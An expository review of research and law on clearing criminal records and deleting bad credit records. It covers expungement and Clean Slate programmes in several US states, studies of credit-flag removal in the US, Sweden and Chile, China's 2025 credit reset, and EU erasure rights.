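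Bushway told the Commission that offenders mostly don't specialise in one type of crime, and that the type of a person's last offence is only a modest guide to the type of the next. An employer that considers only offences related to the job may therefore gain little safety, as when a bank rejects an applicant convicted of theft but hires one convicted of assault.

DeWitt and colleagues would instead apply one risk limit to everyone, with or without a record, and set it at a level that a clear majority of people without records can meet. A firm that hires 20-year-olds with no convictions already accepts a risk of about 2.2%, so safety can't be its reason for turning away the 35-year-old with the old felony, whose risk is the same.

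Above that level, letting a record lapse exposes other people to some extra risk, but two arguments for it remain. First, a punishment should end, as Fenwick and colleagues say. Second, the record may be causing part of the risk. Bushway pointed out that researchers measure reoffending when criminal records already count against people, so some of the people in their data may have gone back to crime because nobody would hire them. If so, the hazard rates overstate the risk those people would pose once their records lapsed.

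## Does clearing criminal records help the people who had them?

Clearing criminal records should help people if the records keep them out of work and being out of work pushes some of them back into crime. Most US states now offer a way to clear records. Sealing hides a record from most users, and expungement removes it or sets it aside. The exact effect varies by law, and some states use "expungement" for what others call sealing. Research on the results looks contradictory, because people who applied for expungement later found more work at better pay, but people whose records the authorities cleared without an application mostly did not.

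### People who ask for a clean record

Michigan let people ask a court to expunge a conviction five years after their sentence or release, provided it was their only one. Prescott and Starr (2020), in *The Power of a Clean Slate*, describe how this worked up to 2011. They followed almost 10,000 eligible people and found that only 6.5% obtained an expungement within five years of becoming eligible. Lawyers and advocates told them that many people had never heard of the law. Applicants had to follow 11 instructions, which involved fingerprints, copies, and trips to a police station and a courthouse, and spend about $100. A judge could then refuse, and about a quarter of recent applications have failed.

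People who got through all this rarely reoffended. Police arrested 7.1% of them again within five years, and courts convicted 4.2%.

People whose records were expunged also did better at work. In *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, Prescott and Starr (2019) compared each recipient's employment before and after expungement, adjusting for the person's earlier trend and for economic conditions in Michigan. A year later, recipients were 13% more likely to have a job. Their wages were over 22% above their earlier trend, mostly because people with little or no work had found some.

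The effect on wages is hard to measure because people choose when to apply, and they were especially likely to apply after losing a job or taking a pay cut. Suppose a woman usually earns $6,000 a quarter. She loses her job, earns $3,000 one quarter and $2,000 the next, and applies for expungement because she is looking for work. A year later she earns $5,500 a quarter. Her wages have risen by 175% since she applied, and the gain looks even bigger compared with her earlier trend, which was heading for zero. But she might have found the same job with the conviction still on file, and she earns less than she used to. Economists call the drop in earnings before she applied an Ashenfelter dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who studied the earnings of people in job training.

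Prescott and Starr acknowledge the problem but give two reasons to think most of the gain is real. Employment began to rise when people received the expungement, not when they applied, which was usually three to six months earlier. And people who received one within about a year of becoming eligible, whose timing depended mainly on the five-year wait, gained nearly as much as everyone else. The second reason is weaker, because people who apply as soon as the law allows may have planned for it, and people that organised are probably doing other things to find work too.

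### Felonies reduced in alphabetical order

Agan, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions*, studied a county where the timing of record reductions had little to do with people's motivation. In November 2014, California voters passed Proposition 47, which turned some theft and drug felonies (serious crimes) into misdemeanors and let people with old convictions for those crimes have them reduced too. In San Joaquin County, the public defender's office filed the petitions without waiting for people to ask, and its clerks worked through the list largely by surname. Suppose they reached Alvarez in 2016 and Morales in 2018. The first letter of a surname doesn't affect how much someone wants to work, so if a reduction helps, Alvarez should do better in the job market than Morales in 2017.

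Some people phoned the office and asked, and staff moved them up the queue. Nobody kept a list of the callers, but the researchers could guess who they were because their petitions went in before the clerks reached their letter. The researchers counted 655 likely petitioners and 4,967 people who had probably not asked.

Tax records showed no measurable change in employment for the second group, and the researchers could rule out a gain of more than 3.6 percentage points in the year of the reduction. The likely petitioners' results were closer to those of Prescott and Starr's recipients. They were 12% more likely to have a job in the year of the reduction than in the year before, but their employment had started to rise before the reduction. Employment rose similarly among petitioners whose convictions were more than seven years old, which California generally bars screening firms from reporting.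 Most employers could not have seen the change to those records, so the petitioners' own efforts are a more likely cause. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers suggest that people may ask for a reduction as part of a broader effort to improve their working lives.

But the seven-year limit also weakens the main result. About 94% of the people who hadn't asked for a reduction had convictions more than seven years old, so the study mostly tested a change that few employers could notice. Employment did seem to rise among the small number with convictions from the last four years, though their records still showed a misdemeanor.

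People may have gained nothing because they didn't know their records had been cleared. To test this, the researchers and the public defender's office picked 4,610 people at random out of 8,969 and tried to tell them by phone, letter, email and text. They did no better in employment than the others. But the office could confirm reaching only about a quarter of the 4,610. If the news raised employment by four points among those people and nobody else heard it, the average for the whole group would rise by one point, which is too little for a trial of this size to detect reliably. So not knowing may still explain part of the lack of gains.

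### Three laws that cleared records unasked

In their larger study, *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (2024), Agan, Garin and colleagues looked at laws that can leave a person with no visible record. They linked court records from Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Bexar County, Texas, to federal tax records. The final version was published in an economics journal in 2026.

| Law | What it hid | Comparison | Effect on employment |
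|---|---|---|---|
| Federal credit-reporting law | Charges without a conviction, after seven years | The same people before and after the seventh year | None found |
| Maryland's reporting law | Convictions as well, after seven years | People in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Texas, where firms could still report old convictions | None found |
| Pennsylvania's Clean Slate law (2018) | Charges without a conviction, whatever their age | People whose charges stayed visible because they owed court fines or fees | None found |

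The first two laws restrict the firms that sell background checks. The federal limit covers jobs that pay less than $75,000 a year, and Maryland's covers jobs that pay less than $20,000, which is more than most people in the Maryland data earned. Employment continued on its earlier trend in the eighth year, when it should have jumped if old records were still holding people back. In Maryland, the trend was similar to that in states where old convictions stayed visible.

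Pennsylvania's law goes further, because the state seals its own files. Between June 2019 and June 2020, it automatically sealed dismissed charges and acquittals, but at first it left out anyone who owed the court money. Agan and colleagues compared how employment changed for people whose records were sealed and for people with similar histories who were left out, a method called difference-in-differences. They looked only at young adults with no convictions. Excluding Philadelphia, which rarely charges court fees, they estimated that sealing raised the share of people with any wages by 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.6 either way. The pandemic hit both groups soon after the sealing began, so the result might differ in ordinary times.

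The law also seals some low-level convictions after ten years, but this comparison didn't cover them. Only the Maryland comparison tested the effect of hiding an old conviction. Agan and colleagues cite similar findings from New Zealand, which hides convictions after seven clean years, and Massachusetts, which limited employers' access to older records. Research in both places found no gain in employment.

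The exception is gig work, such as driving for a ride-hailing app. After the seventh year, the share of people doing it rose by 0.4 percentage points, from a base of 0.3%. The platforms run a background check but don't usually interview applicants or ask about gaps in their work history, so a record can be the only obstacle.

### Why removing a record may come too late

Agan and colleagues think the damage to employment happens early. The share of people with wages from an employer fell from 69% two years before a first felony conviction to 59% five years after it, allowing for age and the economy. Even a misdemeanor charge that led to no conviction was associated with a fall from 77% to 72%. After a first charge, people also moved away from jobs in finance and health care and towards temporary agencies.

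In a survey, half of hiring professionals said they would not hire an otherwise qualified applicant who had faced a misdemeanor drug charge in the previous year, even without a conviction. For charges seven years old, the share who would refuse fell to between 15% and 35%, depending on the charge and the outcome. So by the time the law seals a record, most employers may no longer object to it. But by then the applicant's CV has years of gaps and short-term jobs that sealing the record does not remove, an effect Agan and colleagues call scarring.

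This explanation fits the evidence, including the gig work, but nobody has tested it directly. A person who starts using heroin may lose a job and be charged with a crime in the same month, and might have lost the job even without the charge. Agan and colleagues accept that addiction and mental illness probably account for part of the fall, and clearing the record earlier wouldn't help with that part either.

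### Can both results be true?

Prescott and Starr could be right about the people they studied even if the average eligible person gains almost nothing. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 eligible people have jobs, and that expungement makes the 65 who would apply 13% more likely to work but does nothing for the other 935. Employment among the 65 would rise from 60% to about 68%, or about five more people in work. The Pennsylvania estimate is four more people per 1,000, with a margin of about six either way, so it is consistent with both this effect and no effect.

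The people who apply may also be the ones with the most to gain. Someone with a steady trade and a single old conviction may need only a licence that the conviction blocks. Expungement in Michigan lets them get the licence and gives them the legal right not to mention the conviction. Hiding a dismissed charge from a screening firm's report is a smaller change, and the person it is meant to help may have other problems.

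The results for California petitioners show that some of the gain in Michigan was probably recovery that would have happened anyway, though how much is uncertain. Brookings' *Clean slate laws boost the economy and public safety* (2026) describes record-sealing laws as improving employment. That is a fair description of what happened to people who applied, but a misleading forecast for the hundreds of thousands whose records a state clears automatically.

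A small average effect isn't a strong argument against automatic clearing, though, because clearing one more record costs the state almost nothing once the system is running. Automatic clearing also reaches people who would have benefited from having their records cleared but couldn't manage to apply.

### How a state clears records automatically

Under automatic record clearing, a state seals or expunges records without an application. US states call these Clean Slate laws. Somebody first has to turn the statute into conditions that software can check. Connecticut's are fairly simple:

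1. Erase most misdemeanors after seven years.
2. Erase lower-level felonies after ten.
3. Leave out sex crimes and family violence.

The third condition is hard for software to check. If a man hit his brother and the court file lists only "assault", the file doesn't show that the crime was family violence, and the software may erase a conviction that the legislature meant to keep.

The state then has to find the same case in every official database. The Code of Virginia's *Process for automatic sealing of offenses* requires the courts to send the state police an electronic list of sealed cases at least once a month. Another section, *Automatic sealing of misdemeanor offenses resulting in acquittal, nolle prosequi, or dismissal*, requires the police to search their own criminal-records database every year for people with dismissed charges and no convictions. Matching goes wrong when one file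 has a middle name and the other doesn't, or when a clerk has swapped two digits in a date of birth. In a similar task, Agan and colleagues linked court files to tax records by name, date of birth and place, and matched 91% of the Pennsylvania data but only 73% of Maryland's.

Software applies an exclusion to everyone, including people for whom it makes little sense. In Pennsylvania's first round of sealing, the state sealed only 57% of nearly 7.5 million charges that had not led to a conviction, because the people in the other cases still owed fines or fees. Such a debt is weak evidence that someone acquitted of theft was guilty. The legislature stopped requiring payment of fines and fees for sealing in October 2020, and the state sealed the remaining cases in late 2021.

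Automation also removes some arbitrariness. In Michigan, the chance of getting an expungement varied considerably from county to county, and judges had discretion to refuse. An automated monthly search applies the same rules in every county. Someone still has to hear complaints, as English courts require officials who follow a strict policy to do. In August 2026, *Clean Slate Hearings* (2026), from the Connecticut Department of Emergency Services and Public Protection, listed 16 people who were contesting the department's refusal to erase their convictions.

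### Results in 2026

Connecticut passed its law in 2021 and planned to start erasing records in January 2023. In December 2023, Governor Ned Lamont's office promised in *Governor Lamont Announces Thousands of Old, Low-Level Convictions in Connecticut* (2023) to clear 178,499 convictions for more than 80,000 people within a month. By April 2025, the state had cleared only about 13,000 people, according to Connecticut Public (2025), a local broadcaster. The state cleared the backlog in July 2026, when officials said they had erased the records of all 170,000 eligible people, in nearly 350,000 cases. Connecticut Public's *After years of delays, CT clears Clean Slate criminal erasure backlog* (2026) attributes much of the delay to old computers.

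Delaware's first automated batch, in June 2026, cleared more than 64,000 cases, over three times as many as the state had processed in all of 2025, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Announces 64,000 Cases Cleared in Clean Slate Automation* (2026). The backlog was more than a million cases. By October, officials had expunged nearly 280,000 low-level crimes, according to Hill's *Delaware accelerates criminal expungements but some don't know if records are cleared* (2026).

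Virginia also passed its law in 2021, and gave the police four years to rebuild their computer systems, according to the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Virginia enacts significant record reforms in 2025*. The start was then delayed by another year. Sealing of convictions was due to begin on October 1, 2026. It covers only a short list of misdemeanors, such as shoplifting, trespassing and disorderly conduct, seven years after the conviction. The state police estimated that automatic sealing would apply to about 112,000 convictions and 942,000 misdemeanor charges that had not led to a conviction, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Another 733,000 people would be able to petition. If they petitioned at Michigan's rate, fewer than 48,000 would have a sealed record after five years.

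New Jersey has no system for automatically clearing convictions, seven years after it passed a law to create one. About 1.49 million people are waiting, according to *New Jersey Promised a Clean Slate Seven Years Ago* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a think tank. The institute blames the law for setting no deadlines and giving no agency clear responsibility. A bill now before the legislature would make the courts' administrative office search for eligible records every month and send lists to judges, who would have 30 days to sign the orders. It would also require the courts to clear the backlog by 2030.

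### Old copies, and people nobody told

Connecticut cleared criminal records for years without any way of telling the people who had them. In March 2026, officials were still working out how to notify them (Connecticut Public, 2026). An opinion piece by Baber (2026) is headlined *CT erased 170,000 criminal records. Most of those people don't know it*. Some people in Delaware also don't know that their records were cleared.

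People who don't know that their records were cleared may keep admitting to convictions they no longer have to mention, or not apply for jobs at all. A notice could also help them catch mistakes, because sealing a state's files doesn't change the copies that others have already made. Suppose a screening firm buys a county's court records in March, the county seals one of the cases in June, and an employer orders a report in August. Unless the firm has updated its files, the employer will still see the case. An applicant who doesn't know that the case was sealed will assume the report is right and won't know to complain.

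Virginia law requires firms that buy and sell criminal records to register with the state police and delete sealed records. If a firm refuses, the person with the sealed record or the state's attorney general can sue it for damages, according to the Legal Aid Justice Center.

It isn't clear how often old copies of a record undo its sealing. Agan and colleagues found no non-conviction charges older than seven years in one large firm's reports, which covered more than 11 million charges. Big firms can evidently obey a date limit, but tracking sealed cases is harder. A firm can work out a case's age from its own files but has to learn from the state which cases a court has sealed. Employers can also search the internet, where news stories and mugshots may survive. Agan and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because most employers would have to be doing it.

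### Does clearing records endanger anyone?

Opponents of record clearing say that employers have a right to know about convictions and that the police need to see them. The concern about the police is easy to address, because Pennsylvania and Virginia both keep sealed records open to the police and courts, but the objection about employers is harder to answer.

Prescott and Starr report that over 2009 and 2010, Michigan police made about 6.6 arrests for every 100 adults in the state, but only 4.7 for every 100 people with an expungement. Those people had one conviction and at least five clean years, and had completed the paperwork and satisfied a judge. Automatic clearing also includes people who could not have met all those conditions. Prescott and Starr expect somewhat higher arrest rates among them, but argue that the rates would be higher still if the records stayed public, because unemployment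 and homelessness make crime more likely.

That reply depends on cleared records helping people get jobs or homes. If Agan and colleagues are right that automatic clearing hardly changes employment, it probably doesn't prevent much crime by helping people find work, but that doesn't mean it causes crime.

Prescott and Starr also point out that a public record doesn't stop anyone from offending. It may help one employer avoid a risky applicant, but he then works somewhere else or stays unemployed. This argument is convincing for a warehouse job, where he is no more dangerous than he would be on the street, but less so for a care home job, which would give him access to people who can't protect themselves.

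### When employers have to guess

Some places have "ban the box" rules, named after the box that applicants often had to tick if they had a conviction. Employers can't ask about convictions on the application form, but they can check later in the hiring process. Supporters hope employers will be less likely to reject someone over an old conviction once they have met them. Agan and colleagues cite recent research that found no gain in employment from these rules for people with records.

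These rules may also hurt people who have no record. Agan and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 25% of Black men in the United States have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of other men. An employer who wants to avoid hiring people with felony convictions, but can't ask about them, may use race as a clue. If he rejects every Black man who applies, about three-quarters of the men he rejects will have no felony conviction.

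Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr's separate studies of clearing records point in opposite directions, but they worked together on *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018). They sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after new rules barred employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. The applicants had names that employers would probably read as either Black or white. Among employers that had asked the question, white applicants got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more after it.

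Record clearing should create less of this guessing. It leaves the background check in place, so applicants without a record can still prove they don't have one, and it usually hides only old or minor convictions. But if a state started clearing recent and serious convictions, employers would learn less from a clean check and be more tempted to guess.

### What wages don't measure

Tax records show who has wages, but not who has been able to rent a flat. Mary Valdovinos, 34, told Connecticut Public that landlords and employers had turned her down over the last decade because of old drug convictions, which Connecticut has now erased (*Thousands in CT had criminal convictions erased this year*, 2025). If she finds a better home but keeps the same job, none of these studies would count it as a benefit. They would also miss the benefit to a parent who can now help on a school trip, or to anyone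 paid in cash.

Another Connecticut woman whose record the state erased said at a press event in March 2026 that the law "gave me back my dignity". Wage data can't confirm or refute that. Restored dignity may matter even to people who will never look for work again, but someone has to tell them that their records were erased.

The largest gap in the evidence is on records cleared soon after the event. If the scarring explanation is right, clearing should help most in the first months, before gaps in a CV build up. But the newest charges in the Pennsylvania study were already about 18 months old when the state sealed them. For Black defendants, the estimates suggest that sealing a new charge would raise employment by 2.7 percentage points and that the gain shrinks as the charge ages, but this is an extrapolation and could be due to chance.

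Clearing records early also deprives employers of the most useful information. In Bexar County, a recent record, even without a conviction, strongly predicted another charge within five years. For people whose charges a court has dismissed, the presumption of innocence is a good reason to accept that loss, and Pennsylvania now seals such charges with no waiting period. Researchers could study the people it has cleared this way to test whether clearing records sooner helps people more.

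## Who gains and who loses when bad credit records are deleted?

Deleting a bad credit record is easier to study than sealing a conviction, because old copies of a sealed conviction may survive and researchers can't be sure when employers stopped seeing it. A default or bankruptcy comes off the credit report on a date the person can't choose, and the score changes at once. Researchers can then see in the file how much the person borrows and whether they repay. Because lenders use credit files to set prices for everyone, researchers can also look for effects on people who had nothing to delete.

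### When the flag comes off

US credit bureaus flag the file of anyone who goes bankrupt, and federal law makes them remove the flag after ten years. In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market*, Musto (2004) studied Chapter 7 bankruptcies, in which the debtor gives up assets above a legal limit and the court cancels most debts. He followed 44,353 former bankrupts and 20,000 other people in Experian files from 1994 to 1997, and checked whether the former bankrupts' scores changed more in the tenth year than in other years.

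People whose credit files were otherwise good gained the most when their bankruptcy flags were deleted. Those who already outscored 40% to 50% of people without a bankruptcy passed another 19% of them in the year of the deletion, and their credit card limits rose by about $1,800. People in the bottom tenth gained almost nothing, presumably because lenders could still see many other problems in their files.

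The gains didn't last. In the month the flag was removed, scores in a smaller set of monthly data were about 10 points above what the old score predicted. After 18 months, they were about 10 points below. Only 96 people in that comparison lost their flags, but the larger data set supports the finding. By September 1997, former bankrupts who had lost their flags owed about $8,200 more than people who had started with the same scores and debts, and they were more likely to be behind on a payment. Musto called the rule "market efficiency in reverse" because it led lenders to give people more credit than they could handle.

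The weakness of this long-run comparison is that the other people had never been bankrupt. *Bad Credit, No Problem* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019) instead compares people who filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 13 with those who filed under Chapter 7. Chapter 13 filers repay part of their debts over three to five years, and the credit bureaus voluntarily remove their bankruptcy flags after seven years instead of ten. For three years, then, only the Chapter 7 filers still have a flag. The two groups had followed nearly identical paths before the seventh year, so the paper treats the difference that opened up afterwards as the effect of removal.

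After the records were deleted, credit scores rose by 9 points, from an average of 594. Three years later, card limits were $1,328 higher, on a base of $2,784, and card balances were $781 higher. The share of people with a mortgage rose by two percentage points within a year. Dobbie and colleagues found no sign within three years of the later damage that Musto reported, and they mention another recent study that didn't find it either. The reversal Musto found may have been specific to the 1990s or to his comparison group.

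The deleted information was still useful to lenders. Among people with the same credit score, those with a recently removed bankruptcy flag were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card in the next three years than those who had never filed, whose rate was 19.3%. For mortgages, the gap was 11.1 points, on a base rate of 11.7%. A seven-year-old bankruptcy evidently still adds risk, whereas RAND estimates that an old misdemeanor adds almost none after five clean years.

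### Credit records and jobs

Many US employers check applicants' credit reports, and critics say this traps people who can't repair their credit without a job. Dobbie and colleagues linked bankruptcy filings to the tax records of about 3.5 million people and found that removing the bankruptcy flag from credit reports had almost no effect on employment or earnings. They could rule out gains of more than 0.4 percentage points in employment or 0.4% in earnings three years after removal. Their explanation is that an old bankruptcy predicts loan default but not job performance. People whose flag had been removed were about as likely as others in the same industry and wage band to be in the same job three years later.

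*The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2018) found a quite different result among people in Sweden who had defaulted on pawnshop loans. The country's main credit bureau used to delete defaults once a year, at the end of December, so a default from January 1999 stayed on file for nearly four years and one from December 1999 for little more than three. From October 2003 the bureau had to delete each default exactly three years after it happened. Earlier deletion raised employment by about three percentage points and earnings by about 7% over the next year. People whose defaults stayed on file longer lost about four times as much in earnings as in credit.

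Dobbie and colleagues suggest that a bad credit record is a much worse sign in Sweden because financial trouble is rarer there. They cite surveys in which 0.6% of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage, while 20.8% of American households were late on a debt. The gap looks much smaller in credit files. *Should Defaults Be Forgotten* (Bos and Nakamura, 2014) reports that about 7% of Swedes and 9% of Americans had a payment at least six months late in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. The age of the records may matter more. Swedish records were deleted after three years and American ones after seven, when many employers may no longer have cared about them, as with old criminal charges.

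Eleven US states have tried to help people with bad credit by restricting employers' credit checks. Some studies cited by Dobbie and colleagues found that employment rose in the areas with the lowest credit scores, but one found that Black applicants became less likely to find work, a problem also seen with "ban the box" laws. Many of the restrictions took effect around the Great Recession, so their effects are hard to separate from the recession's.

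### Why people with clean files can pay more

Suppose that the 1,000 applicants who faced the five-year rule have files that are otherwise alike, and that each default costs the lender $6,000. The 200 with a past default have a 15% chance of another, and the other 800 have a 5% chance. If *p* is the chance of default, the lender breaks even when it charges each borrower

6,000 × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

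Once the old defaults disappear, the lender sees 1,000 identical applicants. It expects 7% of them to default.

| Applicants | Charge when lenders see old defaults | Charge after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 200 with a past default | $1,059 | $452 |
| 800 with a clean record | $316 | $452 |

When the records are deleted, the lender charges everyone the same $452, which economists call pooling. The people who had defaulted save $607 each, and the others pay $136 more. If nobody changes their behaviour, the lender collects the same amount, and deletion only moves money from one group to the other. But people do change their behaviour, and if 200 of the borrowers who hadn't defaulted drop out because of the higher charge, the default rate among those who remain rises to 7.5% and the charge has to go up to about $486.

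Where past defaults are common, deleting the records can cut off people with clean files from credit altogether. A lender like Dobbs's refuses anyone whose risk is above 13%. In another group of 1,000, 600 people have an old default and an 18% risk, and 400 have clean files and an 8% risk. The lender approves the 400 if it can see the records, but if they are deleted, it has to treat everyone as a 14% risk and approves nobody.

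The largest test of deleting bad credit records came in 2012, when Chile made credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, about a fifth of its adults. Andres Liberman, Christopher Neilson, Luis Opazo and Seth Zimmerman trained models to predict default with and without the deleted information, which showed whose apparent risk had risen and whose had fallen. People whose apparent risk fell borrowed 11.8% more after the deletion. People whose apparent risk rose, especially poorer people with no defaults and short borrowing histories, borrowed 6.4% less. Total borrowing fell by 3.5% because that group had accounted for much more of the borrowing. Zimmerman concludes in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that policies which restrict information often "hurt the kinds of people you intend to help".

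Poor people with clean records did lose, but poor people with defaults gained, and the law was meant to help them. *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* (Jansen, Nagel and colleagues, 2022) estimates that removing US bankruptcy flags benefits former bankrupts substantially and reduces total welfare only modestly. Someone who cares more about the worst off could reasonably accept that trade-off, though the example above suggests that some of the people who lose are badly off too.

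There are signs of the same pattern in the United States after 2017, when the credit bureaus removed court judgments and other public records, except bankruptcies, from people's files. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports that a year later, people whose records were removed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits rose by 6%, and so did their card debt. Among people who had never had a public record, credit shifted from those in parts of the market where such records were common to those in parts where they were rare.

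### Does a fresh start make people more careful?

Pooling concerns people who have already defaulted, but a deletion rule also affects whether people default. Elul and Gottardi (2007), in *Bankruptcy*, modeled entrepreneurs who have to keep borrowing to finance risky projects. In their model, the prospect of deletion weakens the incentive to avoid failure because it shortens the punishment. Deleting the record after a failure strengthens that incentive, because the entrepreneur then has a restored reputation to lose.

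An invented example shows how deleting records sooner can help people who default but also weaken the incentive to avoid default. Suppose a clean file saves Irene Dobbs $400 a year in cheaper credit, and she could have avoided her 2022 default by working extra shifts that would have cost her the equivalent of $2,000. If a default stays on file for seven years, it costs her $2,800, so she is better off working the shifts. If it stays for three years, it costs her $1,200, so she is better off defaulting.

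Once a borrower has defaulted, a second default may do little further damage. In Sweden, where a lower credit score is better, deleting a person's last remaining default improved the score by 14 points on average, but deleting one of several improved it by only two. Someone with a default on file therefore has less to lose from another default than someone whose file has just become clean.

Elul and Gottardi conclude that the best law includes some forgetting if two conditions hold. First, borrowers must be patient enough, because the benefits of a good reputation come only later. If Dobbs valued each year's $400 half as much as the previous year's, even a lifetime of cheap credit would be worth less than $800 to her, and a clean file would do little to make her careful. Second, low effort must not waste too much money. Some people who get a fresh start will make little effort to repay, and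 if each of them wastes a lot, the losses outweigh the benefit from those who try.

No lender would forget bad records voluntarily, so Elul and Gottardi argue that the government has to require it. In the pooling example, a lender that secretly kept the old records could charge the 800 clean borrowers $400 instead of $452 and take them all, leaving its honest rivals with the 200 riskiest customers.

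The balance probably also depends on why people default. A short retention period can't encourage defaults that people couldn't prevent, and research that Musto cites links many US bankruptcies to medical costs. But people who can plan a bankruptcy may find it more attractive if the flag will be removed sooner. Musto found that after losing their flags, former bankrupts were more likely to fall behind in states that let debtors keep more property, though this again comes from his small monthly sample.

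Bos and Nakamura tested the theory on the 2003 change in Sweden, which cut the average time a default stayed on file from three and a half years to three. They found each predicted effect. Banks tightened their standards when they learned of the change, so a person with a given score could borrow less. People whose defaults the bureau deleted sooner went on to default more often. But more people had clean files, and they got enough new credit that unsecured lending to households rose overall, without a rise in total defaults. Unlike in Musto's study, scores stayed better for at least two and a half years after a deletion.

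Bos and Nakamura cautiously conclude that the shorter period may have been an improvement. But Swedish default records include unpaid parking tickets and debts as small as 100 kronor (about $13), which are weaker evidence about a person than a bankruptcy. A six-month change also doesn't show what would happen if a country deleted defaults after one year.

### Clearing small debts

China's central bank tried a different design. On December 22, 2025, it announced that its national credit reporting system would stop showing certain overdue debts, in what Du (2025), in *China to Go Ahead With One-Off Personal Credit Reset for Small Defaults*, describes as the system's first major reset. According to the People's Bank of China's *Q&As on the Notice of the People's Bank of China on Arrangements*, a record qualified if

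1. it was a personal debt in the bank's own credit reporting system,
2. it became overdue between January 1, 2020 and December 31, 2025,
3. the overdue amount was no more than 10,000 yuan (about $1,420), and
4. the borrower repaid it in full by March 31, 2026.

Nobody had to apply or pay a fee, and the bank warned that anyone asking for money in the scheme's name was a fraudster. Debts repaid by the end of November 2025 were removed from credit records on January 1, 2026. The bank promised to update the records for later repayments by the end of the month after repayment. The government was also trying to revive shrinking household borrowing, according to The Standard's *China to scrub small overdue debts from credit records*.

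Officials said the policy did not relax credit discipline, China Daily reported. The design supports this claim. When the bank announced the scheme, only nine days of the qualifying period remained, so few people could have run up a debt in the hope of having the record deleted. The repayment condition also gave people with old arrears a reason to pay by March. The risk is that people will expect a repeat. The bank can say that debts from 2026 onwards don't qualify, but borrowers know it could announce another one-off scheme in 2031.

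The limit applies to each debt separately. A borrower who repaid three overdue debts of 9,000 yuan each could clear all of them, while one who repaid a single overdue debt of 11,000 yuan could clear nothing. A cleared debt still appears in the report, but now with a repayment status of "normal" and an overdue amount of zero. A lender that trains a scoring model on these reports may therefore be counting people who paid late as having paid on time.

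Americans have argued for years about whether medical debt, which people seldom choose to take on, belongs on credit reports. A bill to stop credit bureaus from using paid medical debts passed the House of Representatives in 2010 and then stalled, as Bos and Nakamura mention. The bureaus dropped paid medical collections themselves in 2022, and unpaid ones under $500 in April 2023. Victor Duarte, Julia Fonseca, Divij Kohli and Julian Reif compared people with medical debts just below and just above $500, and in 2025 reported no evidence that the deletion had helped people get credit. The small debts may have added little to what lenders could learn from the rest of the file. In January 2025 the CFPB issued a rule to take the remaining medical debts off credit reports, but a federal court in Texas struck it down that July.

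### What lenders can work out anyway

Musto reasoned that removing the flag would change little if lenders had another way to learn about old bankruptcies. Removal had large effects in the 1990s, and Dobbie and colleagues also found large effects for flags removed between 2002 and 2011, so lenders in those years evidently relied on the credit bureaus.

A lender with detailed data may still be able to infer who has had a bankruptcy deleted. It could take customers whose bankruptcy flags are still visible and train a model to recognise them from other facts, such as low card limits, few accounts older than ten years and no mortgage. It could then run the model on applicants with no visible flag. The model will make mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants have a deleted bankruptcy, and the model picks out 70 of them along with 90 of the other 900. More than half of the people it marks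 as former bankrupts have never been bankrupt. Many of them may be young people or recent immigrants with short credit files.

The simplest way for a lender to recover a deleted record is to keep its own copy. US limits on old information apply to credit bureaus, not lenders. Musto thought that a card company could apparently refuse someone over a 12-year-old bankruptcy that it had recorded itself. He thought this might give card companies a reason to merge and combine their files, though the law might restrict the use of records acquired that way. Swedish lenders, by contrast, are not allowed to store what they see in a credit report. After March 2029, a new car lender will have no easy way to find out about Dobbs's default, but the card company she failed to pay can go on refusing her for as long as it keeps its records.

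## When does the law require old records to be erased or ignored?

In the European Union, the card company that Irene Dobbs failed to pay would need a reason for every year it kept her default on file.

Lawmakers have four main ways to make an old record stop counting. Suppose a court convicted a man of theft in 2010 and a newspaper reported it. The law can require officials to **delete** the conviction from their files. It can make search engines **hide** the article from searches for his name, while the article stays online. It can **ban the use** of the conviction, so that an employer who knows about it cannot legally hold it against him. Or it can treat the conviction as **spent**, which in Britain means he can legally answer no when most employers ask if he has a criminal record, though the police keep the record.

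### Storage limits and the right to erasure

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has been the EU's main data protection law since 2018. Article 5 lets an organisation keep data that identify a person only for as long as the purpose of using them requires, with longer periods allowed for archives, research and statistics. It sets no number of years, so in Kaplow's terms it is a standard, and each lender has to choose a period and defend it if a regulator asks.

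Article 17 lets people request erasure themselves on any of six grounds, according to *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. The most useful grounds for someone with an adverse record are that the organisation no longer needs the data, that it processed them unlawfully, or that the person has successfully objected to their use. The others cover withdrawn consent, a legal duty to delete, and data that online services collected from children. The organisation can still refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal duty or official task, public health, archives and research, or a legal claim. So a newspaper can usually keep an accurate report of a trial, and a benefits office can keep the record of a debt that the law requires it to recover.

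Article 10 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for data about crime. Only an official authority may keep a complete register of convictions, and anyone else needs specific permission in law to process data about offences. A firm that bought court records in bulk and sold background checks, as American firms do, would usually be breaking the law in Europe. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the EU applied the article to Latvia, which let anyone look up a driver's penalty points, and ruled that Latvia had not shown this was necessary for road safety.

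The right to erasure helps only people who use it. In 2025, 32 regulators asked organisations how they handled requests, and 764 replied. Most had received no requests in two years. Customers were fairly willing to make requests, but job applicants and people applying for public services were less willing, even though an old record may harm them more. Michigan's expungement law also helped only people who used it.

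The regulators mostly rated compliance as average, and in formal investigations they found that refusals to erase data were generally justified. But many organisations did not erase back-up copies and gave no reason, and some thought they had complied by closing a person's account while keeping the data. Actual compliance may be worse, because the EDPB suspects that some of the nearly 8,000 organisations the regulators contacted did not reply for fear of an investigation.

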